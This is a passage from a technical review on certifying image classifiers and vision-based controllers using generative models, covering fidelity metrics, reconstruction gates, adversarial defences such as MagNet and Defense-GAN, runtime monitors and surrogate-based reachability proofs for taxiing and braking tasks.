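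FID doesn't support any of the premises, because it compares only means and covariances, which don't show whether any particular real image is covered or any generated one is valid. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN had quite good FIDs for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall. Photographs in these classes vary little, so missing much of the variation hardly affects FID. They also compared two settings of a face generator that had nearly the same FID. One produced high-quality faces with less variety, while nearly all faces from the other were low quality.

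### Testing the scores

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current scores of this kind are flawed. They collected failures reported in earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned each into a small test on artificial data with a precise pass mark. They ran six pairs of scores through the tests. Fourteen of the tests check whether a score responds properly to what it is supposed to measure. Precision and density each passed eight of these, and recall and the coverage score each passed five. The best recall-type score, a probabilistic variant, passed seven.

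Every score failed a test in which the real and generated data differ greatly in one dimension and not at all in many others. Two random points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions are about 14.1 apart. Shifting one of them by 3 in a single dimension increases the distance to only about 14.5, so the nearest neighbours hardly change. Generated images that lack a smear on the camera lens could differ from real ones in this way.

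Another test uses two cubes that share a fifth of their volume, so the correct score is 0.2. None of the scores were close to 0.2 in high dimensions. All of them changed with dataset size, and many still did at around 10,000 data points.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score is suitable for deciding whether a generator is good, which a safety argument needs to establish, rather than which of two generators is better. They acknowledge that artificial data are less complex than real data, but argue that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in harder ones.

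Some failures don't matter for a certificate. In one test, the generated data spread so widely that their range covers the real data, but few generated points fall near the real ones. Räisä and colleagues accept either high or low recall in this test, as long as it is consistent. For a certificate, recall should be high, because the proof also covers outputs that the generator rarely produces.

Some faults in these metrics appear only in high dimensions. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, show that two generators equally far from the real data can get vastly different precision and recall. They propose symmetric versions of both scores. In tests by Räisä and colleagues, only these versions fully passed the check for this fault, but they failed many of the other checks.

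Scores for actual generators are also hard to interpret. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a recall of 0.57 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, while Vashist and colleagues report 0.35 for the same model using newer features and k = 1. In their evaluation, the model IMM had higher recall than DiT-XL/2 when run for a single step but was worse on every other measure. IMM's recall peaked at two steps and fell with more, even though the average distance from real images to its outputs kept shrinking.

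Random variation is a smaller problem. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that recall varied about twice as much between random samples as independent draws would, because each new sample changes the balls as well as the points. But with 50,000 images, recall was 0.31 with a standard deviation of only 0.004.

### Proposed replacements

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) aims to fix both the outlier problem and the lack of a meaningful scale. One older generator had a density of 2.47 on CIFAR-10 because four odd photographs, including a mostly grey ship and a camouflaged cat, had balls so large that each contained more than 10,000 of the generator's 50,000 images. Clipped Density limits each ball's radius to the median radius and each generated image's contribution to 1, which lowered this generator's score to 0.00. In the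 number-line example, Clipped Density is 75%, which is the share of valid outputs.

Clipped Coverage gives full credit to the ball around a real image only if the ball contains at least k generated images. Salvy and colleagues calibrated Clipped Coverage and Clipped Density so that replacing a share x of perfect images with bad ones lowers each score by x. The best generators scored about 0.4 on CIFAR-10, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to a mix of 40% good images and 60% bad ones. A GAN for chest X-rays scored 0.06 on Clipped Density and 0.03 on Clipped Coverage.

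Clipped Coverage's meaningful scale is an improvement, but a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of real images lie farther than ε from the generated set. The calibration assumes that bad images fall outside every real ball, and the tests used images of pure noise, whereas the errors of actual generators are usually subtler.

*CADMA* (2026) criticises most existing recall-type scores for checking only where the generated images lie and not whether their frequencies match the real data. It proposes a score that includes the frequencies, which is probably better for evaluating a generator but not for evaluating a certificate. Clipped Coverage, which also takes frequency into account, has the same drawback.

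*GICDM* (2026) corrects for hubs, which are points in a high-dimensional space that are near neighbours of unusually many other points and so distort any distance-based score. The correction works with various scores.

Vashist and colleagues report average distances from real to generated images, which can be calculated without using balls. A developer could use the same distances to report the share above ε, which relates directly to the coverage premise.

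### Do results on generated inputs predict results on real ones?

One can also check whether f behaves similarly on generated and real inputs, without measuring fidelity. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, compared five classifiers on each of three image tasks. They drew latent vectors at random or encoded real images to get them. They then measured each classifier's accuracy on the decoded images, its accuracy after adding random noise to the latent vectors, and the size of the latent step needed to change its answer.

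Classifiers that withstood larger latent steps tended to be more accurate on ordinary real images, but not more robust to pixel changes. The accuracy result agrees with the link Stutz and colleagues found between on-manifold robustness and generalisation. It is evidence about which classifier is better, but it does not show how often any one of them fails. Buzhinsky and colleagues say their main assumption is that a well-trained generator samples from the real distribution.

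Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *GREAT Score*, estimate a classifier's average robustness from generated images alone. They ask a generator for an image of class c and compute

g = √(π/2) · max(f_c − f_k, 0),

where f_c is the probability that f gives to class c, and f_k is the highest probability that it gives to any other class. The GREAT Score is the average of g over many images. According to their theorem, it is a lower bound on the average Euclidean change needed to make f answer wrongly. They say that the bound holds "with respect to" the generator, so it concerns generated images only.

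As stated, the theorem can't be true for every classifier. If f is always right and completely certain, g is about 1.25 for every image, even if a tiny change would reverse f's answer. The bound does hold if we first average f's outputs over normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, but that gives a different classifier. The GREAT Score is therefore better for ranking classifiers than for certifying their robustness.

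To test the ranking, Li and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 networks on 500 images from StyleGAN2. They compared the resulting ranking with RobustBench, a public ranking based on attacks on real test images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.66. It rose to 0.90 after they rescaled the networks' confidence to match the results of an attack on generated images. On ImageNet the correlation was 0.8, but with only five networks, a random ranking would do at least as well about 7% of the time. CIFAR-10 generators that produced better images also gave rankings closer to RobustBench.

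Ranking networks correctly on generated images doesn't imply that their error rates match those on real images. Li and colleagues also ran the RobustBench attack on the generated CIFAR-10 images, and all 17 networks withstood it more often than on real ones, by 5 to 14 percentage points and 11 on average. Using the generated images alone would therefore have overestimated every network's robustness. They call it crucial that the generator approximates the real distribution well, and they also assume that it produces valid images of the requested class.

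In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a certified system on real data from a different source. In their system, AuditAI, the classifier and the generator share an encoder, and the rest of the classifier computes its answer from the latent vector. The verifier proves that this answer stays correct in a small latent region around the vector, so the proof does not use the generator. The generator is still needed to see what a change in the latent vector means, such as a turned face or a brighter sky.

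Bharadhwaj and colleagues checked their generator of chest X-rays in two ways. A pneumonia detector trained on real X-rays gave the intended label to 85% of images from the smallest latent range and 75% from a range four times as wide. Up to a quarter of the images may therefore have had the wrong label, unless the detector was wrong, though the researchers call them highly reliable. They also showed people pairs of real and generated X-rays. People did little better than guessing up to a latent range of 1, but picked out the real image more than 70% of the time from a range of 4.

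The test on new data used classifiers trained on one collection of X-rays and 5,000 images from another. Accuracy was 84% for pneumonia and 86% for fluid in the lungs, compared with 80% and 81% for classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes. This suggests that the training helps with real images. But the verifier had certified an error rate of at most 12% for the pneumonia classifier under latent changes, using test images from the original collection. On the new collection, the error rate was 16% even without latent changes. The difference could be chance, since the figures varied by several points between training runs, but a certified error rate need not hold under new conditions.

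Another test came closer to checking what a certificate is supposed to guarantee. Bharadhwaj and colleagues took 1,000 images certified against changes in brightness and altered the brightness directly in the pixels. They report that 96 of the images were open to attack, or 85 when the certificate covered a wider latent range. They see this as a sign that the certificates hold for real changes, but it also means that up to a tenth of the certified images may fail under the kind of change the certificate is meant to cover. The true share could be lower, because they used a verifier to decide which images were open to attack, and a verifier can fail to prove an image safe even when no attack exists.

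AuditAI users are supposed to encode each new image and check whether its latent value for an attribute such as brightness lies within a published range. That range comes from an average over the training images, but each proof covers only a small region around one image. A new image can therefore pass the check without lying in any region the verifier has examined.

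## Admitting a real input only if the generator can reconstruct it

AuditAI's check looks only at a new image's latent value. A stricter check, the reconstruction gate, also compares the image itself with what the generator can produce. It handles a real input x in four steps:

1. Find a latent vector z for x, either by running an encoder or by searching for the z whose output is closest to x.
2. Check that z lies in the certified region Z.
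3. Measure the distance d = ‖x − G(z)‖.
4. If d is below a threshold η, accept x and use the answer f(x). Otherwise abstain, for example by passing x to a person or a backup system.

Accepting an input x shows that it lies close to G(Z). The argument for a single unlabelled input requires this closeness instead of coverage.

### When acceptance extends the certificate

A classifier gives every label a score and answers with the highest. The margin of y at x is the score of y minus the highest score of any other label:

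g(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), over all k other than y.

Suppose that the margin is at least m on every generated input, and that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If z is in Z and x is a distance d from G(z), then

g(x) ≥ g(G(z)) − Ld ≥ m − Ld.

This is positive whenever d < m/L, and f then predicts y. A gate with a threshold of at most m/L therefore extends the certificate to every input it accepts.

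Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first formal lower bounds on how far a particular input must move to change a classifier's decision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives such a bound from the margin and the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest valid L. Those bounds start from one test image, but here the starting point can be any generated image, so m has to be the smallest margin on the whole generated set.

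With m = 0.6 and L = 3, the radius is 0.2. An input at distance 0.15 has a margin of at least 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, so f predicts y. At distance 0.25, the lower bound is −0.15, so f may or may not predict y. If L limits how fast each score changes, rather than how fast the margin changes, the margin can shrink twice as fast and the radius falls to 0.1.

A verifier that uses bound propagation already computes a lower bound on the margin, which can serve as m. A single image with a small margin lowers m for all of Z, so it may help to split Z into parts and give each part its own m and threshold.

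### A realistic value of L

Ordinary image classifiers have an L much larger than 3. Fawzi and colleagues found that a change of 0.02% of a typical image's norm, or less, was enough to fool a strong CIFAR-10 network on a quarter of the images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 30, so the change has a norm of about 0.006. If the margin on such an image was 0.6, L must be at least 100, and the radius is at most 0.006. The CIFAR-10 generator of Wong and Kolter had a typical reconstruction error of about 3.9, which is 650 times as large. Even with L = 3, the radius would be about 20 times too small.

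Some networks have a small L by design. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies classifiers whose list of scores never changes by more than the input does, which makes a robustness guarantee easy to compute. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so L = √2.

Averaging f's scores over random pixel noise also limits L. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the proof by Li and colleagues uses a value of √(2/π), or about 0.8, for L. With a standard deviation of σ, L is about 0.8/σ, so σ of about 0.27 is enough to bring L down to 3. But the margin of 0.6 must then hold for the averaged classifier on all of G(Z), which a proof about the original f doesn't establish.

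The developer can also have a verifier prove the stability premise directly, without using L. This can give a larger radius, because L has to allow for the steepest change anywhere in the relevant region. If L is estimated from sampled gradients, it may be too low, and the gate would then accept inputs the certificate doesn't cover.

As with pixel balls, the regions for different classes can't overlap. If a generated 5 and a generated 6 are a distance D apart, the radii around the two sets can't add up to more than D, so the generator has to reproduce similar digits very accurately.

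A related approach avoids reconstruction by classifying the encoder's output. If the prediction is certified within a radius R of the encoded image, and the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the prediction also holds within R/L of the original image. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) proves this for randomized smoothing and uses encoder layers that preserve length, so L = 1. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) proves it for classifiers that compare an encoded image with stored examples, and stresses that without a limit on L, the latent radius implies nothing about changes to the image.

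### Search errors, thresholds and abstention

The derivation holds for any latent vector z in Z whose output is close enough to x, even if another vector would give a closer match. A poor search returns a larger distance than necessary, which can make the gate abstain needlessly but can't produce a false guarantee. The gate can therefore try a fast encoder first and run a slow search only on inputs that fail. It must compute G(z) with the same generator that the verifier analysed.

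Developers usually choose η from the reconstruction errors of normal data, which have no connection to m/L. Suppose 30% of held-out images have an error below 0.2, 95% have an error below 0.5, and m/L is 0.2. With η = 0.2, the gate abstains on 70% of images. Raising η to 0.5 reduces that to 5%, but the proof then doesn't cover about two thirds of the accepted images.

Even a low abstention rate can be a problem. At 30 frames a second, a gate that rejects 0.1% of ordinary frames rejects one every 33 seconds on average. The derivation doesn't establish how often x passes, so the developer has to measure the rate on held-out inputs, which can be unlabeled. Even if the average rate is low, the gate may reject nearly every input from some group. For example, if the generator never learned to draw fog, the gate may rarely abstain until the weather turns foggy, then abstain on every frame.

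An attacker may also be able to force abstentions. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) limits how much the encoder and decoder can stretch distances, which bounds how far a small change in the input can move the reconstruction. In a version without random sampling, changing x by δ moves its reconstruction by at most Aδ, where A is the product of the two limits, so d grows by at most (1 + A)δ. If d = 0.05, η = 0.2 and A = 2, d stays within the threshold for any change of up to 0.05, and the gate still accepts the changed input if its latent vector stays in Z.

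### Unfamiliar inputs that pass

Reconstruction error is a popular test for unfamiliar inputs because an autoencoder trained on one kind of data often reproduces other kinds badly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) adds a picture of a shoe to 10,000 handwritten digits, and the shoe has the highest error. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with low error, so the error is not a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

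Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain why this happens. If all training points lie on the diagonal of a plane between (1, 1) and (2, 2), an autoencoder with one latent coordinate may learn to reproduce the whole diagonal, including (1000, 1000). Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder can have zero reconstruction error on a point arbitrarily far from all the training data. Networks with piecewise-linear neurons can behave the same way, because beyond the edge of the data no more neurons switch on or off, so the network is linear there.

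Bouman and Heskes also found such inputs for autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s had a reconstruction error of 0.014 on a shape that resembled none of them, while its lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Another, trained on 0s and 1s, had an error of 0.022 on a mixture of the two and at least 1.61 on the training digits. A threshold set from the training errors would accept both shapes.

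The requirement that z lie in Z helps with the first shape, whose latent vector lay outside the area the training digits occupied. It probably would not help with the second, which came from where the two classes meet. A low error can also be correct for an unusual input. The second autoencoder also reproduced an unusually slanted 1 well, though few training digits resembled it.

Whether these failures occurred depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and they sometimes disappeared after one pass through the data and reappeared after the next. Good results on a few known anomalies are therefore weak evidence, and Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the latent space for unwanted inputs that the autoencoder reproduces well.

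Some developers set the threshold using anomalous images as well as normal ones. One of the automatic validators that Riccio and Tonella tested compares reconstruction scores on the two sets and places the threshold between the two groups of scores. The threshold therefore depends on which anomalies the developer collected.

With a proved radius, f still gives the certified answer on a strange input that passes the gate, so the guarantee holds. But that answer may be wrong or meaningless. The gate can accept any member of G(Z) at distance zero, because the generator produces it exactly, even if it is malformed or its true label has changed.

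In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) generated digits at random until they had 1,000 that a classifier labelled differently from the generator's intended label, which took 300,256 digits. On inspection, 663 of the 1,000 were valid errors. The other 337 were too confusing even for a person or did not show the intended digit. A gate built on that generator could accept all 337.

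### MagNet and Defense-GAN

The gate began as a defence against adversarial examples, with no proof of robustness. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) puts two safeguards in front of an existing classifier. A detector rejects an image if an autoencoder reproduces it badly. A "reformer", also an autoencoder, replaces each image that passes with a reconstruction, which the classifier then labels. The detector was meant to catch large changes and the reformer to remove small ones.

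They chose the highest threshold that kept false rejections of normal images below a set limit. For handwritten digits the limit was 0.1% per detector, and accuracy on normal images fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5%, and they added two more detectors that compare the classifier's output on an image with its output on the reconstruction. Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The defence performed well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the autoencoders. On digits, it rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of the adversarial examples from nine of the ten attacks.

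Meng and Chen reported that their defence failed against attackers who knew everything about it. They argued that such a defence is just a new classifier, which must have adversarial examples of its own unless it is practically perfect. As a partial remedy, they trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each use. This raised accuracy from about 0% to about 80%, as long as the attacker couldn't predict the choice.

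*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the autoencoder with a GAN. Like the modified classifier of Fawzi and colleagues, its defence returns f's answer for the generated image nearest the input. It searches for that image from several random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the average reconstruction error on real images shrinks to zero under ideal training, in which case replacing normal images with their reconstructions would hardly change them. In practice, training is not ideal and the search is only approximate.

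Later attacks designed against the defence defeated it. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports that Defense-GAN's accuracy on attacked digits at first appeared to be 96%, that an earlier attack reduced it to 55%, and that the paper's own attack reduced it to 3%. The images from this last attack stayed close to real test images and were exact outputs of the generator, so replacing an input with the nearest generated image no longer helped. A strict threshold on the distance between the input and that nearest image would not have stopped them either.

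Jalal and colleagues also described a version that can reject inputs, called Invert and Classify, as a step toward their attack. It rejects x if the distance between x and G(z) is at least η and otherwise returns f(G(z)). They reduced its accuracy to 0%.

They also derive a condition under which Invert and Classify would be safe. If the gate accepts both x and a changed version x′ at most ε away, their reconstructions are less than 2η + ε apart, by the triangle inequality. If f gives the same answer on any two generated images that close together, the change can't affect the result, however badly the search performs.

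A single continuous generator for all classes can't meet this condition if its latent space is connected. The label f assigns has to change somewhere along a path from a 5 to a 6, and there are generated images just before and just after the change. Separate certified regions for the classes could meet the condition if their generated sets are at least 2η + ε apart.

The defences that failed had no proof that f was right on the generated images, and they set η from the reconstruction errors of normal data rather than from a proved radius. An attacker only needed to find an image that the generator could reproduce and that f mislabelled. With a proved radius of m/L, f cannot mislabel an image whose true label is y if it lies within that radius of an image generated from the certified region. An attacker can still cause an abstention, or find an accepted image whose true label is not y.

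A developer with a certificate for G(Z) could also avoid the need for m and L by classifying the reconstruction instead of the original, as Defense-GAN does. However, the reconstruction may lack whatever decides the label, just as the copies of church photographs lacked the people. A threshold small enough to exclude such cases may be as hard to meet as m/L.

### Verifying over a learned distribution

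Byun and Rayadurgam treated a variational autoencoder as a model of the inputs a system should expect, much as software engineers test a program against a model of its environment. They used it to generate tests and to measure how varied a set of tests is. For the measurement, they divided each of eight latent coordinates into three ranges, which gives 6,561 combinations, and counted how many contained at least one encoded image. The standard training digits filled 88.8% of them. A developer could use the same count to find parts of Z where no known real input is encoded.

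They also built a runtime monitor, which scores the latent vector and ignores the reconstruction error. With κ latent coordinates, its confidence is

conf(z) = exp(−‖z‖² / 2κ).

This score is 1 at the centre of latent space and about 0.61 for a typical random latent vector. In a prototype aircraft taxiing system, the monitor ran in real time and could flag unusual cases. Its scores for a normal view, the end of the runway, an area with skid marks and the runway's edge roughly matched how common each was in the training data.

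This monitor can't replace the gate's distance check when f works on the image itself. If the encoder ignores a smear on the lens, a clean image and a smeared one get the same latent vector and the same confidence. Only the distance from the image to its reconstruction would reveal the smear. Byun and Rayadurgam left open whether variational autoencoders are suitable for formal verification.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*. Their method, DFV, joins the decoder to the network and verifies a property over a latent box that runs from −c to c in every coordinate. One property required a clothing classifier to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it predicted "sneaker". The decoder had only two latent coordinates and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons, because existing verifiers could not handle much more.

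With c = 3, the box contains 99.5% of random latent vectors. One verifier proved 25 problems on this box, across 20 properties tried five times each. The verifiers proved none of them on the original network, where the property has to hold for every possible image, including pure noise.

Toledo and colleagues also used reconstruction to judge the counterexamples that their tools found. They had a larger autoencoder reproduce each one and measured the similarity between the two images, where 1 means identical. The median similarity was below 0.1 for counterexamples found without DFV, most of which looked like noise, and above 0.6 for those found with DFV. Many of these scored higher than the median real test image, but a bland, blurry picture may be easier to reproduce than a detailed real one. The score therefore shows that the counterexamples found with DFV are far better than noise, but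 not that they are realistic.

The network in their second experiment, which steers a drone, was too large for the verifiers, so they only searched for counterexamples. They found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with an autoencoder's decoder and two with a GAN. They argue that a violation found only without a generator is probably invalid. That is reasonable if the generator covers the real inputs, but the search would also find fewer violations with a GAN that leaves out some kinds of road. They say that further work is needed to guarantee that the generative model is faithful.

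*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses an invertible generator, called a flow, with as many latent coordinates as the image has pixel values. This flow changes volume by the same factor everywhere, so the images that are most likely under the flow correspond exactly to a simple region around the centre of latent space. The user chooses a probability, such as 99%, and a formula gives the region's size. Linear constraints describe the region, so existing verifiers can work with it.

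An invertible generator also simplifies the gate. It reconstructs every real image exactly from that image's own latent vector, so d is always 0. The gate only has to check whether z lies in Z, and the certificate then covers x itself, without a margin or L. However, the latent space is much larger, with 784 coordinates for a small digit image instead of two, which makes proofs harder. The 99% is also a probability under the flow, so if the flow fits the distribution poorly, the gate may reject far more than 1% of real images or accept many unfamiliar ones.

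### Monitors that accompany a certificate

The system needs a fallback for when the gate abstains. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a common design in which a gate checks the actions that a learned controller proposes and switches to a certified backup if it rejects one. ("Generator" there means the source of the actions.) This design is meant to let engineers retrain the controller without repeating the safety argument, but according to the paper, a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this. A reconstruction gate doesn't allow it either, because the values of m and L are proved for a particular f and a particular generated set, and have to be proved again if either network is retrained.

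*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves part of the proof to runtime. Its certificate is a function, often a neural network, whose properties guarantee that a controlled system stays safe. A monitor observes the system's state, computes a region that contains every state it could soon reach, and has a verifier check the certificate there. In a simulated satellite docking task, this added little overhead. A monitor for an image classifier could similarly verify a small latent box around each new z instead of all of Z beforehand. But Wu and colleagues allowed up to 20 minutes per proof for such boxes, far too long to keep up with a camera.

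Other monitors give statistical guarantees. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) encodes recent camera images as a latent vector and computes a lower bound, at a chosen confidence level, on how well the system meets a safety requirement. The bound comes from recorded episodes in which the true state is known, so the method needs episodes that represent the conditions of use but not accurate reconstructions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor's validity depends on the representation it uses to observe the world. A monitor that receives only latent vectors can't react to anything the encoder leaves out.

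Conditions can also change after the developer has measured the abstention rate. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) continuously tests whether a controller's observed behaviour still fits the assumptions of its safety certificate, and keeps the chance of a false alarm within each episode below a set limit, however long the monitor has been running. A similar test could track how often a reconstruction gate rejects inputs, and raise an alarm when fog or a dirty lens raises the rate. It would not detect a change that leaves reconstruction distances the same, such as a new group of writers whose 7s look like the 1s that the gate already accepts.

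## Verifying a controller whose camera has been replaced by a generator

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a controller acts many times a second, and each action affects the next image it receives. A safety claim about a controller therefore concerns whole runs, for example that a car always stops before it hits an obstacle. Proving this requires knowing which images the camera might deliver from every state the car can reach, and nobody has a formula for that. Researchers instead replace the camera with a generator, called a perception surrogate. It takes the vehicle's state s, such as its position and speed, and a latent vector z, and returns an image G(s, z). The controller f turns the image into an action, and known equations of motion turn the action into the next state.

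Coverage is harder to satisfy here than for a classifier. The generated image has to match the real one at the same state, so an image of the view from 3 metres left of the centreline doesn't count as a match when the aircraft is 3 metres right of it. The match also has to hold in every frame of a run, and a run in the braking benchmark described below can last 238 frames. If 0.1% of frames had no close generated counterpart, and such frames occurred independently, 21% of full-length runs would contain at least one. Such a frame might not cause a crash, but the proof would not cover the run.

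### Taxiing on a simulated runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway. A network takes an 8 by 16 pixel greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

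They trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each labelled with p and θ. The GAN also has two latent inputs between −1 and 1, meant to capture other changes along the runway, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. They also trained a smaller, fully connected generator with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, because most verification tools need plain networks of this kind. When they trained it directly against the GAN's discriminator, it collapsed and seemed to produce only views between two dashes. Training it to imitate the GAN's images worked much better. A proof with the collapsed generator would have left out the views that contain a dash, and the verifier's output would not have shown the omission.

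The proof then took four steps:

1. Divide all positions within 11 metres of the centreline and all headings within 30 degrees into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, have the verifier compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent vectors in Z.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in one time step later.
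4. Work backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edges and mark every cell from which the aircraft might get there.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell is guaranteed to stay on the runway as long as its images come from the generator. At every position on the runway, the cells with a reasonably small heading error are unmarked. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft that starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline gets close to it within 16 seconds and stays there. The verifier allows any z in Z at every step, so the proof also covers unrealistic runs in which the dashes appear and vanish at random.

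In their initial results, images from the edge of the latent space often had artefacts, so they restricted both latent inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8. They had drawn these inputs uniformly during training, so the restriction removes 36% of the latent vectors. They then checked that it had barely reduced coverage, as anyone who restricts Z should.

To measure coverage, they looked for the closest generated image to each training image at the same aircraft state. They used a verifier instead of an ordinary search, so each distance is the true minimum to within a set tolerance. They defined recall as the share of training images within a distance r of a generated image, and plotted it for every r. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The training image farthest from the generator's outputs differed from its closest match by a slight shift in the angle of the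 runway's edge line. For the collapsed generator, the worst match lacked large parts of a dash.

This recall measures pixel distance and takes all of Z into account, so it is closer to what the coverage premise requires than recall scores based on random samples. Its weak point is the data, which are the generator's own training images. They come from a simulator and show 200 metres of one runway. The aircraft crosses that stretch in 40 seconds, and after that it may meet skid marks or painted signs that nobody has compared with the generator's outputs. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

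### Emergency braking

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) attributes much of this method's looseness to rounding the set of reachable states up to whole cells after each step. A car that creeps forward by a centimetre may then count as being anywhere in the next cell, and after enough steps the analysis counts it as having reached the obstacle. The paper's remedy is to join two or three time steps into one large network and round only at the end. On the taxiing task, joining two steps shrank the region in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240.

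They also introduced a harder task, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. The controller sees a 32 by 32 pixel grey image and adjusts the brakes 20 times a second. A GAN generates the image from the distance and four latent inputs. Random simulations with the GAN found crashes from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. With rounding after every step, the verifier couldn't prove any of the other cells safe, even those where the car was nearly stationary and far from the obstacle. With three steps joined, it proved 2,669 safe, leaving 3,868 (38.7%) unresolved. Letting the controller act only 5 times a second reduced the unresolved share to 3.5%, but the slower reactions also caused crashes from slightly more cells.

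Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved every cell with the same GAN. They verified 6,536 and falsified 3,464, so all but one of the 3,868 cells that had been open were safe. Combining forward and backward analysis helped most, settling 3,774 cells. The verifier computes which states the car can reach by some intermediate time, then works backwards from a crash to show that none of these states can lead to one in the time left. The whole proof took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the previously open cells.

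A falsified cell contains at least one start that leads to a crash, but in most of these cells f does not cause the crash. Full braking in this benchmark decelerates the car at about 7.9 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, no controller could prevent a crash in about 32% of the state space, and the falsified cells make up 34.6% of it.

### A complete proof with an inaccurate generator

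Whether this controller is safe with this generator is settled, apart from possible rounding errors in the software. But the generator's images are poor. Akinwande and colleagues compared them, along with images from their own generators, to 2,487 frames from 50 simulated drives. Their generators, which they call world models, learn to reproduce the camera image at a given state directly, without a discriminator. The table gives the root-mean-square pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity, which compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images.

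| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | small GAN from the runway proof | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
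| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The braking GANs get the average brightness right but lose the structure of the scene. The comparison is a little unfair to them because their latent inputs stayed at the centre of the range, while the colour world model received each frame's true sun altitude. Their training data are also unpublished, so they may have been trained on somewhat different scenes. On the taxiing task, the comparison favoured the small GAN, which had seen the test images in training, but it still scored lower than the world model.

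A complete proof therefore doesn't require a faithful generator. The proof that resolves 100% of the cells uses the generator with the lowest similarity in the table. With the colour world model, the best of the braking generators, the verifier has so far proved 4,677 cells safe and falsified 3,498. It has not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. The colour result is better evidence about the simulator's camera than the grey result, even though it leaves a larger share of cells unresolved.

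Even the colour world model is far too inaccurate for the stability premise. Its pixel error corresponds to about 30 of the 255 brightness steps, while pixel-ball proofs for photographs of the same size usually cover changes of 8 steps or fewer.

The latent region in the complete proof is also tiny. The GAN's four latent inputs may vary only between −0.01 and 0.01, but Cai and colleagues' description of the network lists them as standard normal. If training used that distribution, fewer than one in 200 million draws would fall inside the region, and the images covered by the proof at a given distance probably all look nearly alike. Cai and colleagues say that wider latent ranges still need more scalable methods.

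For the colour proof, Akinwande and colleagues also changed f, replacing the released benchmark's attention network, which estimates the distance, with a convolutional one that is easier to verify. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for the convolutional network and 10 for an attention network of the released size. But the attention network's average error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional one, so a developer may have to choose between the more accurate network and the one with a certificate.

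Cai and colleagues say that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The camera in their experiments is part of a driving simulator, so the gap between simulated and real roads adds to the one they measured.

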